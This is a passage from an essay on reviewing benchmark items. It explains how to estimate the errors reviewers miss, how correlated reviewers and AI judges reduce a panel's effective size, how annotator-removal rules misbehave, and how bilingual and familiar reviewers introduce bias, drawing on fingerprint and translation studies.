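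One reviewer found 20 errors and the other found 15, with 10 found by both, so together they found 25 different errors. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which leaves about five unseen. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya and notes that it requires two independent proofreaders. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The Chapman estimator, a version that is more accurate for small counts, gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5. Its 95% interval extends to about 36, so anything from zero to 11 unseen errors is plausible. Both estimates depend on the overlap between reviewers, so a project with only one reviewer per language can't use them.

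A *shared blind spot*, an error that several reviewers miss for the same reason, makes the estimate too low. Suppose the benchmark has 20 more faulty keys, in which the answer is to lower the dose at once, and both pharmacists habitually do the same. Neither flags any of the 20, so the counts remain 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate remains 30 although there are actually 50 faulty keys. The method can estimate only errors that both reviewers had some chance of finding.

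The estimate can also be too low when reviewers have some chance of finding every error but tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors are easy and each pharmacist finds 90% of them, while 30 are hard and each finds 10%. On average, each pharmacist then finds 21 errors, and they have 16.5 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is about 27, just over half the true number. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method on two automatic searches of prediction markets, which found 49 and 56 markets with 30 in common. Because the searches probably missed some of the same markets, the paper treats the estimate of 91 as a diagnostic and not as a total.

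The estimate can also be too high. If one pharmacist looks mainly for faulty answer keys and the other for unclear wording, their lists will overlap little even if together they miss few errors. False alarms can also raise the estimate. If the second pharmacist also flags five sound items, her list grows to 20 while the overlap stays at 10, and the estimate rises from 30 to 40.

In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a case where they knew the true number. They had a nearly complete index of which parts of a huge computer-checked proof use which others, and compared it with simple text searches. One search found only 16% of the uses between files, and 82% of its matches were real. The overlap estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A better search found 45% of the uses, with 87% of its matches real,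 and the estimate was still 1.14 times the true number. When one of the two lists is complete, as the index nearly was, the excess comes only from false matches, however many uses the search misses. A benchmark owner should therefore settle which objections are valid before making the estimate, and count only those.

Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Takamatsu and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers knew the true number of defects because they had put 15 to 29 back into each document. Benchmark owners can likewise test the method on items with planted errors before relying on it.

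### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent reviewers is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The correlation is 0 when one reviewer's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when they always err on the same items. Three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent reviewers. With more reviewers, this number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at 0.6 even a hundred reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

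The available measurements come from AI judges, which are easy to test in large numbers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about two independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of at most two independent judges.

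In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The panel still did better than each of its members, which *SynthAVE* attributes to the judges' variety rather than their number. Contracted experts may be less alike than AI models, or more alike if they trained together.

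The effect on a majority vote is easiest to see at the extremes. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer.

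Between these extremes, the effective number does not determine how accurate the vote is. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula describes averages of errors, not majority votes. With three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the majority can be right anywhere from 73.6% to 86.4% of the time. The lower figure, which is worse than a single reviewer's accuracy, applies when reviewers never err alone, since two wrong votes outvote the third.

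To measure the correlation, the owner needs items with known answers. Planted errors can also be used for this if the owner records which reviewers missed each one. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, but they would reveal reviewers who miss almost exactly the same ones.

### Dropping the annotator who disagrees most

Some projects remove annotators who often disagree with the others. Xia and Gomez-Zara studied how 20 language editions of Wikipedia portray the sides in 158 wars (*Framing War Across Languages*, 2026). To check their machine translations and automatic scoring, they hired three annotators for each of four languages. They calculated how often each annotator's answer differed from both of the others' and kept the annotators whose rate was "within one standard deviation of the mean", which removed one Japanese annotator.

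The rule comes from Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*. They removed crowd workers whose disagreement rate was more than one standard deviation "away from the mean". Their rule was evidently one-sided, because they describe the 14.4% of workers they removed as people who frequently disagreed, although read literally, both versions would also remove people who disagree unusually rarely. The percentage also fits a one-sided rule, since on a bell curve about 16% of people lie more than one standard deviation above the mean and about 32% lie that far from it in either direction.

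With only three people, the rule behaves oddly, as these invented disagreement rates show:

| Disagreement rates | Mean | Standard deviation | Two-sided rule drops | One-sided rule drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 13% | 11.3% | 1.5 points | the 13% annotator | the 13% annotator |
| 10%, 30%, 45% | 28.3% | 17.6 points | the 10% annotator | nobody |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 10 points | nobody | nobody |

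The table uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. With three people, the two-sided rule then drops exactly one person unless the rates are evenly spaced or identical. In the second row, it drops the person who disagrees least. Xia and Gomez-Zara kept all three annotators in three of their four languages, so they almost certainly applied the rule only to high rates.

The one-sided rule is also flawed because it drops the person with the highest rate whenever the gap between the top two rates is larger than the gap between the bottom two. It therefore removes someone at 13% in the first row but keeps someone at 45% in the second. If three annotators are equally good and their rates vary symmetrically by chance, the rule drops one of them about half the time. With three annotators in each of four languages, it would remove about two people on average even if all twelve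 were equally good. The removal of one is therefore little evidence that this annotator, who had passed both the entry quiz and the attention check, did poor work.

Removing the person who disagrees most also tends to raise agreement, whether or not that person was wrong. The Japanese agreement figures come from the two people who remained, and the other languages' figures come from three, so the share of items with full agreement isn't comparable across languages. This affects the check on the translations and scores but not the study's main comparison of how the editions portray wars.

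The rule could do more damage in an expert benchmark. If two of three pharmacists lower the dose at once and the third tests first, the third will disagree most often and may be dropped, even though only he could have exposed the faulty answer keys. It is safer to test annotators on items with known answers, set the pass mark before seeing the results, and report the figures with and without any removed annotators.

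### Three experts with one set of answers

Calculations based on the number of reviewers assume that each reviewer worked separately. The records for *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), which tests methods for choosing among a model's solutions to mathematical problems, didn't support that assumption. An earlier version claimed that three independent experts had confirmed one of its findings. Each expert was supposed to have judged 40 pairs of solutions, but an audit found that the three completed workbooks were identical byte for byte.

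The three identical files would give a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement. But even three experts with a 90% chance of agreeing on each pair would agree on all 40 only about 1.5% of the time, and their files would still normally differ in small details. Zheng concludes that the archive holds at most one distinct set of answers, and withdraws both the claim of three independent experts and the results that relied on it. An independent study may still have taken place. For example, someone could have saved one expert's file under three names by mistake.

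An owner can compare the reviewers' files in seconds before calculating any agreement, but this won't catch a reviewer who copies a colleague's verdicts into a new file. To detect that, the owner can check whether reviewers made the same mistaken objections to sound items. Two reviewers who work separately may well find the same real errors, but they are much less likely to raise the same mistaken objections in the same words.

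## When the reviewers are bilingual

Suppose the owner of the drug benchmark wants its 200 items in Polish, Swahili and eight other languages as well as English. Three pharmacists per language would mean 30 contracts, so the owner hires only one per language. Each must know pharmacy, read the language well and report in English, which rules out most pharmacists. With one reviewer per language, the owner has no second opinion on any verdict.

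### Why the work needs two languages

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta dataset for judging whether AI replies in 47 language varieties read like a native speaker's. The team wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers translated them and filled in local details such as a country or a holiday. Annotators had to pass practice tests with English examples before they could start, so someone hired to judge replies in Bengali had to read English too.

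Starting in English lets the owner compare languages, because every version covers the same material. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written from scratch in each language would better reflect how its speakers organise what they say. For the drug benchmark, writing separate items in each language would also avoid translation errors, but a low score in Polish might then just mean that the Polish pharmacist wrote harder questions.

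### Reading through a bad translation

A machine translator might render "blood thinner" in Polish with the word for paint thinner. A bilingual pharmacist would recognise the English phrase behind it, understand the question and approve the item, while a pharmacist who reads only Polish would question the wording. A model trained largely on English may also work out the intended meaning, so the error may not lower its score and can go unnoticed. But the item no longer tests how models handle questions that Polish speakers would ask.

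Most bad translations are less obvious. Translated text often keeps some of the original's sentence structure and uses simpler, more standard wording, which linguists call *translationese*, as *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) explains. The best evidence that seeing the source text makes such faults harder to notice comes from *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). When raters compared the fluency of human and machine translations, those who could not see the source preferred the human versions more strongly than those who could. The machine translations are now old, and none were benchmark items.

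Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared the two ways of reading more directly. Four professional translators marked errors in machine translations of travel reviews and customer support pages from English into Brazilian Portuguese. They first worked without the English text, and a week later they marked the same translations with it. Added up over all the texts, they marked these numbers of major errors:

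| Translator | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 34 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 36 |
| 4 | 81 | 65 |
| Total | 170 | 149 |

Three of the four translators marked fewer major errors when they could see the English, as one would expect if seeing the source makes a bad translation easier to forgive. But they always saw the English in the second round, so they may have marked fewer errors because they were tired or had changed their minds. The third translator marked more major errors with the English. The total number of errors, including minor ones, rose slightly with the English, from 326 to 338. Picinini and Castilho conclude that the two methods give comparable results. The average ratings support this conclusion. In the part of the study that used a single translation system, they were 3.7 out of 5 without the source and 3.8 with it.

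Reviewing a translation without the source is also risky, because a mistranslation can read fluently. The pharmacist's correct answer is to lower the dose by a third. If the translation reads "to a third", it is still good Polish, but the cut is twice as large. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fluent translation can leave out content, reverse a relation or change a name. In the Brazilian study, Picinini and Castilho judged that only 8 of 333 reported errors were impossible to spot without the English, but six of those eight were major. The true number may be higher, since they could count only reported errors.

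### How bilingual reviewers differ from other readers

A Polish pharmacist who reads research in English may know some technical terms only in English. She may accept an English word left in a test item, or a literal translation that no Polish textbook uses. The benchmark's owner can test for this by giving her a list of definitions and asking for the Polish terms before she sees the items. The owner can then check which terms are standard in a current Polish reference work.

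Bilingual reviewers may also have studied abroad or live abroad now. A Polish pharmacist who has spent ten years in London probably knows more about London hospitals than about Polish ones. For MENLO, the supplier recruited people "whenever possible" from places where the language is in common use, checked their location and required a certificate of fluency. That is stricter than asking people whether they speak a language, but fluency doesn't guarantee familiarity with how a particular community talks. Cui and colleagues give the example of annotators who did not know African-American Vernacular English and labelled supportive phrases as hateful.

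Many reviewers are also stronger in one of their languages. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites research in which people with limited proficiency had trouble judging the finer meaning of fluent AI output. A reviewer with weak English may therefore miss a change of meaning, while one whose Polish is rusty may miss unnatural wording. The language of the instructions and rationales could also affect a reviewer's decisions. An owner can check by giving a reviewer a random half of the rationales in English and the rest in Polish, then comparing how many keys she rejects in each half. With 100 items in each half, the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

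### What translation leaves unchanged

A flawless translation can still produce a poor item. Suppose one of the drug items asks which US agency a pharmacist should notify about a dangerous side effect. Translated into Swahili, the item would still test knowledge of American rules, which is of little use to a pharmacist in Kenya. A bilingual reviewer who trained in the United States would know the answer and might see nothing wrong.

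*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) addresses both cultural and linguistic biases in multilingual evaluation. Comparing a translation with its source can reveal only the linguistic ones. The side-effect item would pass that comparison in all ten languages. Reviewers also have to judge whether the question makes sense where people speak the language, and they will do so only if the review form has a place for that judgment.

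Cui and colleagues describe a study that shows how large the cultural part could be. Researchers trained hate-speech detectors on English data from the United States and applied them to translated data from languages such as Korean and Arabic. F1 scores fell by up to 42%, and the detectors missed four times as many hateful posts. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to cultural differences, such as which groups people insult and what counts as offensive. Poor translation may also have contributed, because the comparison changed both the culture and the wording.

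### One reviewer per language

Even if every reviewer reads both languages perfectly, the owner has a problem in comparing their verdicts. The score that a reviewer gives an item can be written as

score = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ₗ + *c*ᵣ + *e*,

where *m* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the effect of item *i*, *b*ₗ is the effect of language *l*, *c*ᵣ is the effect of reviewer *r*, and *e* is chance. If one person reviews all the Polish items and nothing else, the Polish scores always contain both *b* for Polish and *c* for that person. The data reveal only the sum of the two.

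Suppose the Polish reviewer rejects 12% of the items and the Swahili reviewer rejects 4%. The Polish translation may be worse, the Polish reviewer may be stricter, or both may be true. Reviewing 2,000 items instead of 200 would measure the eight-percentage-point gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from the translation and how much from the reviewer.

Reviewers can differ greatly in how many errors they mark. In one part of the Brazilian study, the four translators read the same 41 sentences without the source. One marked 6 errors and another marked 46. If those two had reviewed different languages, an owner comparing the counts would have concluded that one translation was nearly eight times as bad as the other.

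MENLO has this problem in its answer keys. The project hired one expert in each of 43 languages. These experts gave feedback on the prompts and also labelled some of the replies, and their labels serve as the key for testing AI judges wherever they exist. For the other replies, the key is the average rating from a supplier's annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues report three of these annotators per language. (Their statistics list 429 to 530 annotators for each of the four qualities judged, or roughly ten per language, so three was probably the number who rated each reply.)

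One AI judge agreed with the key about which of two replies was better in 82.1% of Turkish cases but only 37.9% of Bengali ones. Annotators agreed with each other about equally in both languages (0.83 and 0.82 on a scale similar to kappa), so careless annotation is unlikely to explain the gap. The judge may be worse at Bengali, or the Bengali key may reflect one person's unusual taste.

Chance also explains much of the gap. The test set has about 38 pairs of replies per language. If the judge were right 60% of the time in every language, chance alone would typically put the best and worst of 47 languages about 35 percentage points apart. The actual gap is 44 points.

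Having more than one annotator per language doesn't remove the problem if each language has its own group. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers about public issues in 14 languages. A model judges whether the values in each answer are appropriate, and two native speakers per language supply the labels. When given a detailed checklist, all ten leading models scored lower in Vietnamese than in Arabic, by about 11 points on average. Training data may explain why models do better in some languages than others, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but Vietnamese and Arabic also had different annotators and questions.

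Comparing models within a language is safer. In Urdu, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.6% against the same labels. Even if the Urdu annotators were unusually strict, they held both models to the same standard. Their labels could still favour a model that happened to share their habits, as the pharmacist's faulty keys favoured model B.

### What larger panels add

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose at random when told to. Their benchmark, RandomBench, has 200 items in which no option should have any advantage. The appendix lists four reviewers for the items, all bilingual in English and Chinese: three doctoral candidates in language processing and a postdoctoral researcher in cognitive science. The main text gives the number of reviewers as three.

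This panel has an advantage for comparing English with Chinese. If the same people check both versions, a generally strict reviewer will be strict in both, so *c* cancels out. But Zheng and colleagues also ran tests in French and Spanish, which are not among the panel's shared languages. Native speakers of those languages helped with both translation and checking, so some may have checked their own work. The panel may also miss cultural associations. A hypothetical item might ask a model to choose between Tuesday the 13th and Friday the 13th. An English-Chinese panel may not know that Tuesday is the unlucky one in Spanish-speaking countries.

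Such details could affect the study's finding that models' preferences change with the language. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always chose tails in a coin toss in English, Chinese and Spanish, but nearly always chose heads in French. The usual French phrase for a coin toss, *pile ou face*, names tails first. If the French prompt used that order, a model that always picks the second option would appear to reverse its preference. Under the written guidelines, reviewers were to check that the options were logically equivalent. Heads and tails are equivalent in either order, so a reviewer could follow the guidelines and still miss the problem.

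In *CULTURE-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test translation of Chinese social-media comments into English. Three graduate students selected the 572 items from 2,205 candidates, and nine bilingual experts handled the grading. Each translation received grades from two of these experts, and three others from the group settled disagreements.

The two grades agreed in 82.46% of cases on whether a translation was effective. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65 if half of the grades were "effective", and less if either verdict was more common. Because the experts rotated between batches, one person's strictness had less influence than it would with a fixed reviewer. But all nine could read Chinese, so rotating them could not reveal what an English reader would fail to understand.

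One comment in a discussion of a tennis tournament calls the player Alexander Zverev "Ziwei", which is also the name of a character in a Chinese television drama. An expert who knows the nickname might accept "Ziwei" in the English version, although most English readers wouldn't know who it meant. The experts' grades also helped train the automatic judge that scores models on the benchmark, so the judge could have learned the same leniency. To check, Wu and colleagues could show some translations to people who read only English and ask who each comment is about.

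X-Value also tested its annotators. Ten of every 50 items served as *anchors*, items whose label the project treated as almost certain. The project accepted a language's annotations only if the annotators marked more than 95% of its anchors as inappropriate. With 50 anchors, an annotator could disagree on no more than two.

The anchors are answers that three AI models (Qwen3-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), rather than human experts, had all judged inappropriate. The test therefore measures agreement with these models, and an annotator who finds several of the answers acceptable in her own country would fail it. It may still be a useful attention check if the anchors are blatantly inappropriate, and some probably are, because the project used an uncensored model to write many of the riskier answers.

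The same three models and two others later rechecked the answers that people had labelled appropriate. When at least four of the five disagreed with a label, the item went back to the annotators. The check did not cover answers labelled inappropriate, so it could only change labels from appropriate to inappropriate. A fairer version would send back both kinds of disagreement, but it would give the annotators more work.

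When the two native speakers disagreed, a third tried to reconcile their labels. If that failed, the project discarded the item and replaced it. X-Value deliberately includes issues on which a society has no settled view, and discarding items this way probably removes some of the most contested ones. Publishing the number of discarded items for each language would show which languages were most affected.

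### Remedies and their limits

Reviewers who can see the English may use it to make sense of a bad translation. The most direct remedy is to have a pharmacist answer the item in Polish without seeing the English and mark anything unclear or unnatural. Picinini and Castilho cite a 2014 test of this approach, in which a subject expert corrected machine translations without the source. The expert confidently corrected 87% of the sentences, and a bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate. About 3.5% of all sentences therefore received a confident but unsuitable correction. At that rate, about one in ten three-sentence items would contain at least one. Current machine translation is much better, so there would be less to correct, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

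The target-language reader should therefore report problems and leave the wording to someone who can see both texts. The American Translators Association's *revision and its kin* warns that a reviser who can't see the source may change the meaning while tidying a clumsy sentence. It describes subject experts who send a puzzling passage back and ask what the writer meant. In countries where pharmacists train in English, the owner may not find a suitable reader who knows only the local language. The closest substitute is a bilingual pharmacist who hasn't seen the English items.

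Bilingual reviewers can also read the translation first and the source second. In *Translation Revision*, a study of nine people revising a translation, those who found the most errors all began with the translated text. The participants chose their own methods, so the better revisers may simply have preferred that order. Still, the owner can easily hide the English until a reviewer has written down a first answer. The owner should also group items that share terms. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* reports that translators who saw sentences in random order could not spot inconsistencies, such as two translations of the same product name.

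Translators, like item writers, should not review their own work, so each language needs a second qualified person. In a small language, that person may be the translator's colleague or former teacher and may hesitate to criticise the translation. The benchmark's owner can have two translators each translate half of the items and review the other half, but each then knows that the other will be judging their work too.

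In *back-translation*, a second translator turns the Polish item back into English without seeing the original, and the owner, who doesn't need to read Polish, compares the two English versions. This would probably expose "to a third" but would be less likely to expose the paint thinner, because the second translator may also guess the intended phrase and write "blood thinner". A stiff, word-for-word translation can pass more easily than a natural one because its back-translation matches the original more closely. The method can also hide choices that English doesn't require. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* notes that some languages force a translator to specify gender or politeness where the source leaves it open. If the Polish version makes the doctor a man, the back-translation may still just say "doctor".

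None of these steps separates a reviewer's strictness from the quality of a translation, so the owner also needs at least two reviewers per language on some of the same items. Having a second pharmacist answer 40 of the 200 items blind, at 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, costs $1,000 per language. If the two reject very different numbers of items, a comparison between languages would depend heavily on who did the reviewing.

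If reviewers' rejection rates typically vary by *s* percentage points (the standard deviation), the uncertainty that this adds to a comparison of two languages is

*s* × √(2/*k*),

where *k* is the number of reviewers per language. With *s* at 6 points, the uncertainty is about 8.5 points with one reviewer per language, 6 with two and 4.2 with four. These figures are standard errors, so even with four reviewers per language, a gap of eight points between Polish and Swahili could be due to the choice of reviewers. The formula also understates the uncertainty if a language's reviewers trained together.

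A pharmacist who can review both Polish and Swahili would link the two languages, as the RandomBench panel links English and Chinese. Few people can do this, and one who grew up speaking Polish may be more lenient in Swahili because she notices fewer faults. The owner can test this by planting the same number of comparable translation errors in both versions and counting how many she finds in each.

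## When the reviewers already know the task

Once a few pharmacists have reviewed the drug items, the owner will probably want to hire them again. They know the forms, need no training and work faster than newcomers. They also remember the items, and by now they may know what the owner wants the benchmark to show.

### Four kinds of familiarity

A reviewer may already know the subject, the project's guidelines, the items or the people who wrote them, and the result the project's team hopes for.

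Reviewers are worth hiring for their knowledge of the subject, but that knowledge has to match the material they review. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) found that fingerprint examiners were better than students at comparing fingerprints, but no better at comparing shoe prints.

Knowing the guidelines helps a reviewer apply the same standard to every item and notice when an item breaks a rule. But a reviewer who is used to the rule that every question has one right answer may stop checking whether each question does.

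A reviewer who has seen an item before can tell whether a revision fixed the problem, but they can no longer answer the item blind, and they may fill gaps in its wording from memory. If they know the item's writer, they may also hesitate to object.

Knowing what result the benchmark's owner hopes for doesn't help a reviewer. If the owner wants to announce that the best models fail most of the items, a reviewer who knows this may take a model's failure as a sign that an item is good.

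Forensic scientists face the same problem of what to tell an examiner. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a test for it. Contextual information *CI* is relevant to the task if

*p*(*E*|*H*, *CI*) ≠ *p*(*E*|*H*) or *p*(*E*|*A*, *CI*) ≠ *p*(*E*|*A*),

where *E* is the evidence, and *H* and *A* are the two competing explanations. Information is irrelevant if it changes only how likely *H* or *A* seemed before anyone looked at the evidence.

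For a drug item, *H* could be that the key is right and *A* that another answer is right. A reviewer needs to know whether the hospital has its own laboratory, because that affects how well the published evidence fits each answer. The reviewer doesn't need to know that a famous professor wrote the key. The professor's name may be a good reason to trust the key, but the key already reflects the professor's opinion, so a reviewer who relies on that opinion adds nothing new.

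### Fingerprint experts who judged the same prints twice

After the Madrid train bombing, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the crime scene to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test whether background information can change an expert's verdict.

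The study recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. It used one archived pair of prints for each expert, which that expert had declared a clear match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert their own old pair and said it was the FBI's mistaken match. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested without notice, and they didn't know that this was the test. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

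One expert called the pair a match again. Three called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The story about the FBI very probably changed the experts' verdicts, although the experiment had only five people and no comparison group of experts who judged their old prints again without the story. With so few people, the 95% interval for the share of experts who would change their minds runs from about 28% to 99%. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) later measured how often examiners change their verdicts without such a story. When 72 examiners were retested after about seven months, they repeated 89.1% of their matches. If each of the five experts had an 11% chance of changing a verdict anyway, the chance that at least four would do so is below 0.1%. If their prints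 were so difficult that each expert's chance was 30%, the chance of at least four changes would still be only about 3%. Most of the changes in the 2012 study were to "inconclusive", whereas three of the five experts reversed their verdict completely.

The story was unusually strong, though, because anyone who believes that a match is a known mistake has good reason to expect a non-match. Weaker hints have had smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their own judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. That isn't far above the 11% that Ulery and colleagues found with no hint.

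Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, studied a task closer to benchmark review, where the reviewer checks someone else's conclusion. They gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. One group saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally known examiner, another saw conclusions from an ordinary trained examiner, and the third saw none. Seeing another examiner's conclusions made experts more reluctant to declare a match. Experts who saw them made four errors and novices made 46, though the study had twice as many novices as experts.

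Pena and colleagues found that hiding case information from examiners, or removing the irrelevant parts, had no effect. But *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias. Journals may be more willing to publish such findings than null results, so that count probably overstates how often the effect appears.

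Unlike an examiner comparing fingerprints, a pharmacist reviewing a benchmark item can look up a guideline or redo a calculation. Hints should therefore matter less for a dose that follows from a formula than for a judgement about which of two treatments is better. The fingerprint finding most likely to carry over is that telling reviewers to ignore the background may not work, so the owner should leave anything they shouldn't consider out of the file.

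This takes some care, because ordinary paperwork often includes irrelevant details. According to *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination reveal whether the suspect has a criminal record. A benchmark owner's spreadsheet can also include the writer's name and a column showing which models failed each item. Deleting those columns takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

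### Training and independence

Reviewers who have never discussed a task will interpret its instructions differently, and some of their disagreements will be misunderstandings. Training can raise agreement by removing these, but it can also raise agreement by removing disagreements in which the reviewer was right and the owner was wrong.

In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) tried to get the benefits of discussion while keeping first judgements separate. Their dataset marks biased wording in sentences from American news articles. The project trained eight master's students as experts, who then relabelled 1,700 sentences that crowd workers had labelled. During each student's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss the labels. The students handed in their labels before each meeting so that they couldn't influence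 one another, and then had to justify them. The project kept only labels that the students could explain, and discarded one annotator's work for this reason.

The students agreed more than the crowd workers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 compared with 0.21. (Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of annotators.) By majority vote, the students also marked fewer sentences as biased, 44% compared with 60%. Their training taught them to distinguish bias from language that is merely polarising, so they may have avoided the common mistake of confusing the two, or they may all have learned the project's stricter idea of bias. The two groups also differed in education and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

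Submitting labels before the group discussion takes little effort and records what each person thought beforehand. It keeps each week's discussion from influencing that week's labels, but discussions from earlier weeks still can. Asking for reasons exposes careless work, but it also favours people who argue well and people whose reasons the project already accepts.

Another approach is to test people before they start. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe POLLUX, a Russian benchmark of 2,100 writing, coding and other tasks. Experts went through selection, training and an exam before grading models' answers against detailed criteria. For criteria specific to a field or task, the project had only enough experts to assign two to each judgement, so a poor grader would have supplied half of the score, which is a strong reason to test graders first. Pairs of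 experts disagreed on 15,300 of roughly 160,000 judgements, and leaving those out didn't change the ranking of the models.

An exam also needs an answer key, and if the project's supervisors write it, the exam selects people who agree with them. Suppose that 60% of pharmacists would lower the dose at once, as the supervisor does, and 40% would test first. Two pharmacists chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If only those who give the supervisor's answer pass, they will all agree, but that answer is no more likely to be right. It is safer to test settled matters, such as unit conversions, and to take the answers from a source outside the project.

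Martynov and colleagues also showed the experts samples of model-written text beforehand, so that they would know its typical patterns. This could help graders notice common faults, but it could also lead them to mark down an answer for sounding machine-written. On a scale that mostly ran from 0 to 2, human-written answers averaged 1.553 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged 1.542, so even a slight bias could have decided which scored higher.

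An owner can check how a training course affects reviewers by giving them 40 items before it and 40 similar ones after it, then scoring both sets against answers from outside the project. If both agreement and accuracy rise, the course has cleared up misunderstandings. If agreement rises from 70% to 90% but accuracy stays the same, the course has mostly taught reviewers to answer alike. With so few items, this check can detect only a large change in accuracy.

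### What the Leipzig mathematicians caught and missed

The 49 mathematicians who wrote the questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* knew their task very well. Of these, 35 spent three days together at the workshop, where they wrote questions in small groups and tried to solve one another's. Their discussions exposed only some of the errors.

After the workshop, a language model reviewed every question and flagged 16 possible problems. The authors then revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the project removed three others. Four wrong answers remained, which the authors corrected during later rounds of testing, after comparisons with the models' solutions. In three cases, they adopted the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth, their corrected answer differed from the model's, which suggests that they reworked the problems instead of simply deferring to it.

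Colleagues from the same field can recognise a weak step in a proof, but they may also miss a mistake because the argument is familiar. A different answer gives the author a specific reason to look for where the two solutions differ. For the drug items, the owner could therefore send a writer the reviewer's answer and reasons, instead of just asking her to check her key again.

The Leipzig project also asked authors to re-examine the questions that no model had solved. This is a sensible way to choose questions, since a wrong answer key makes a question look unsolvable. But it would miss a wrong key if even one model had made the same mistake as the author. It also relies on authors to find their own mistakes.

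The fingerprint data give some idea of how well a second look by the same person works. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners saw pairs that they had wrongly ruled out as matches seven months earlier, and they repeated 30% of those errors. The same examiners had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of all matching pairs in the first test. Difficult prints explain part of the difference, because many examiners made errors on the same pairs. The other 70% of the errors did not recur, so a second look after a long break is worth having. But nobody had told the examiners that they had seen the prints before, whereas an author who returns to a question after a few weeks will usually remember the intended answer.

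### How familiarity changes measured difficulty

Benchmark owners often describe a task by how long it takes a professional, and that time depends heavily on what the professional already knows. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR measured this effect on a handful of real problems in METR's own software. The software's maintainers solved some of the problems, and skilled outside contractors attempted the same ones.

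On the four problems with times for both groups, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Two of the contractors' four solutions did not get full marks. One problem, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools.

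These times matter because METR uses them to measure AI. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it from

*P*(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

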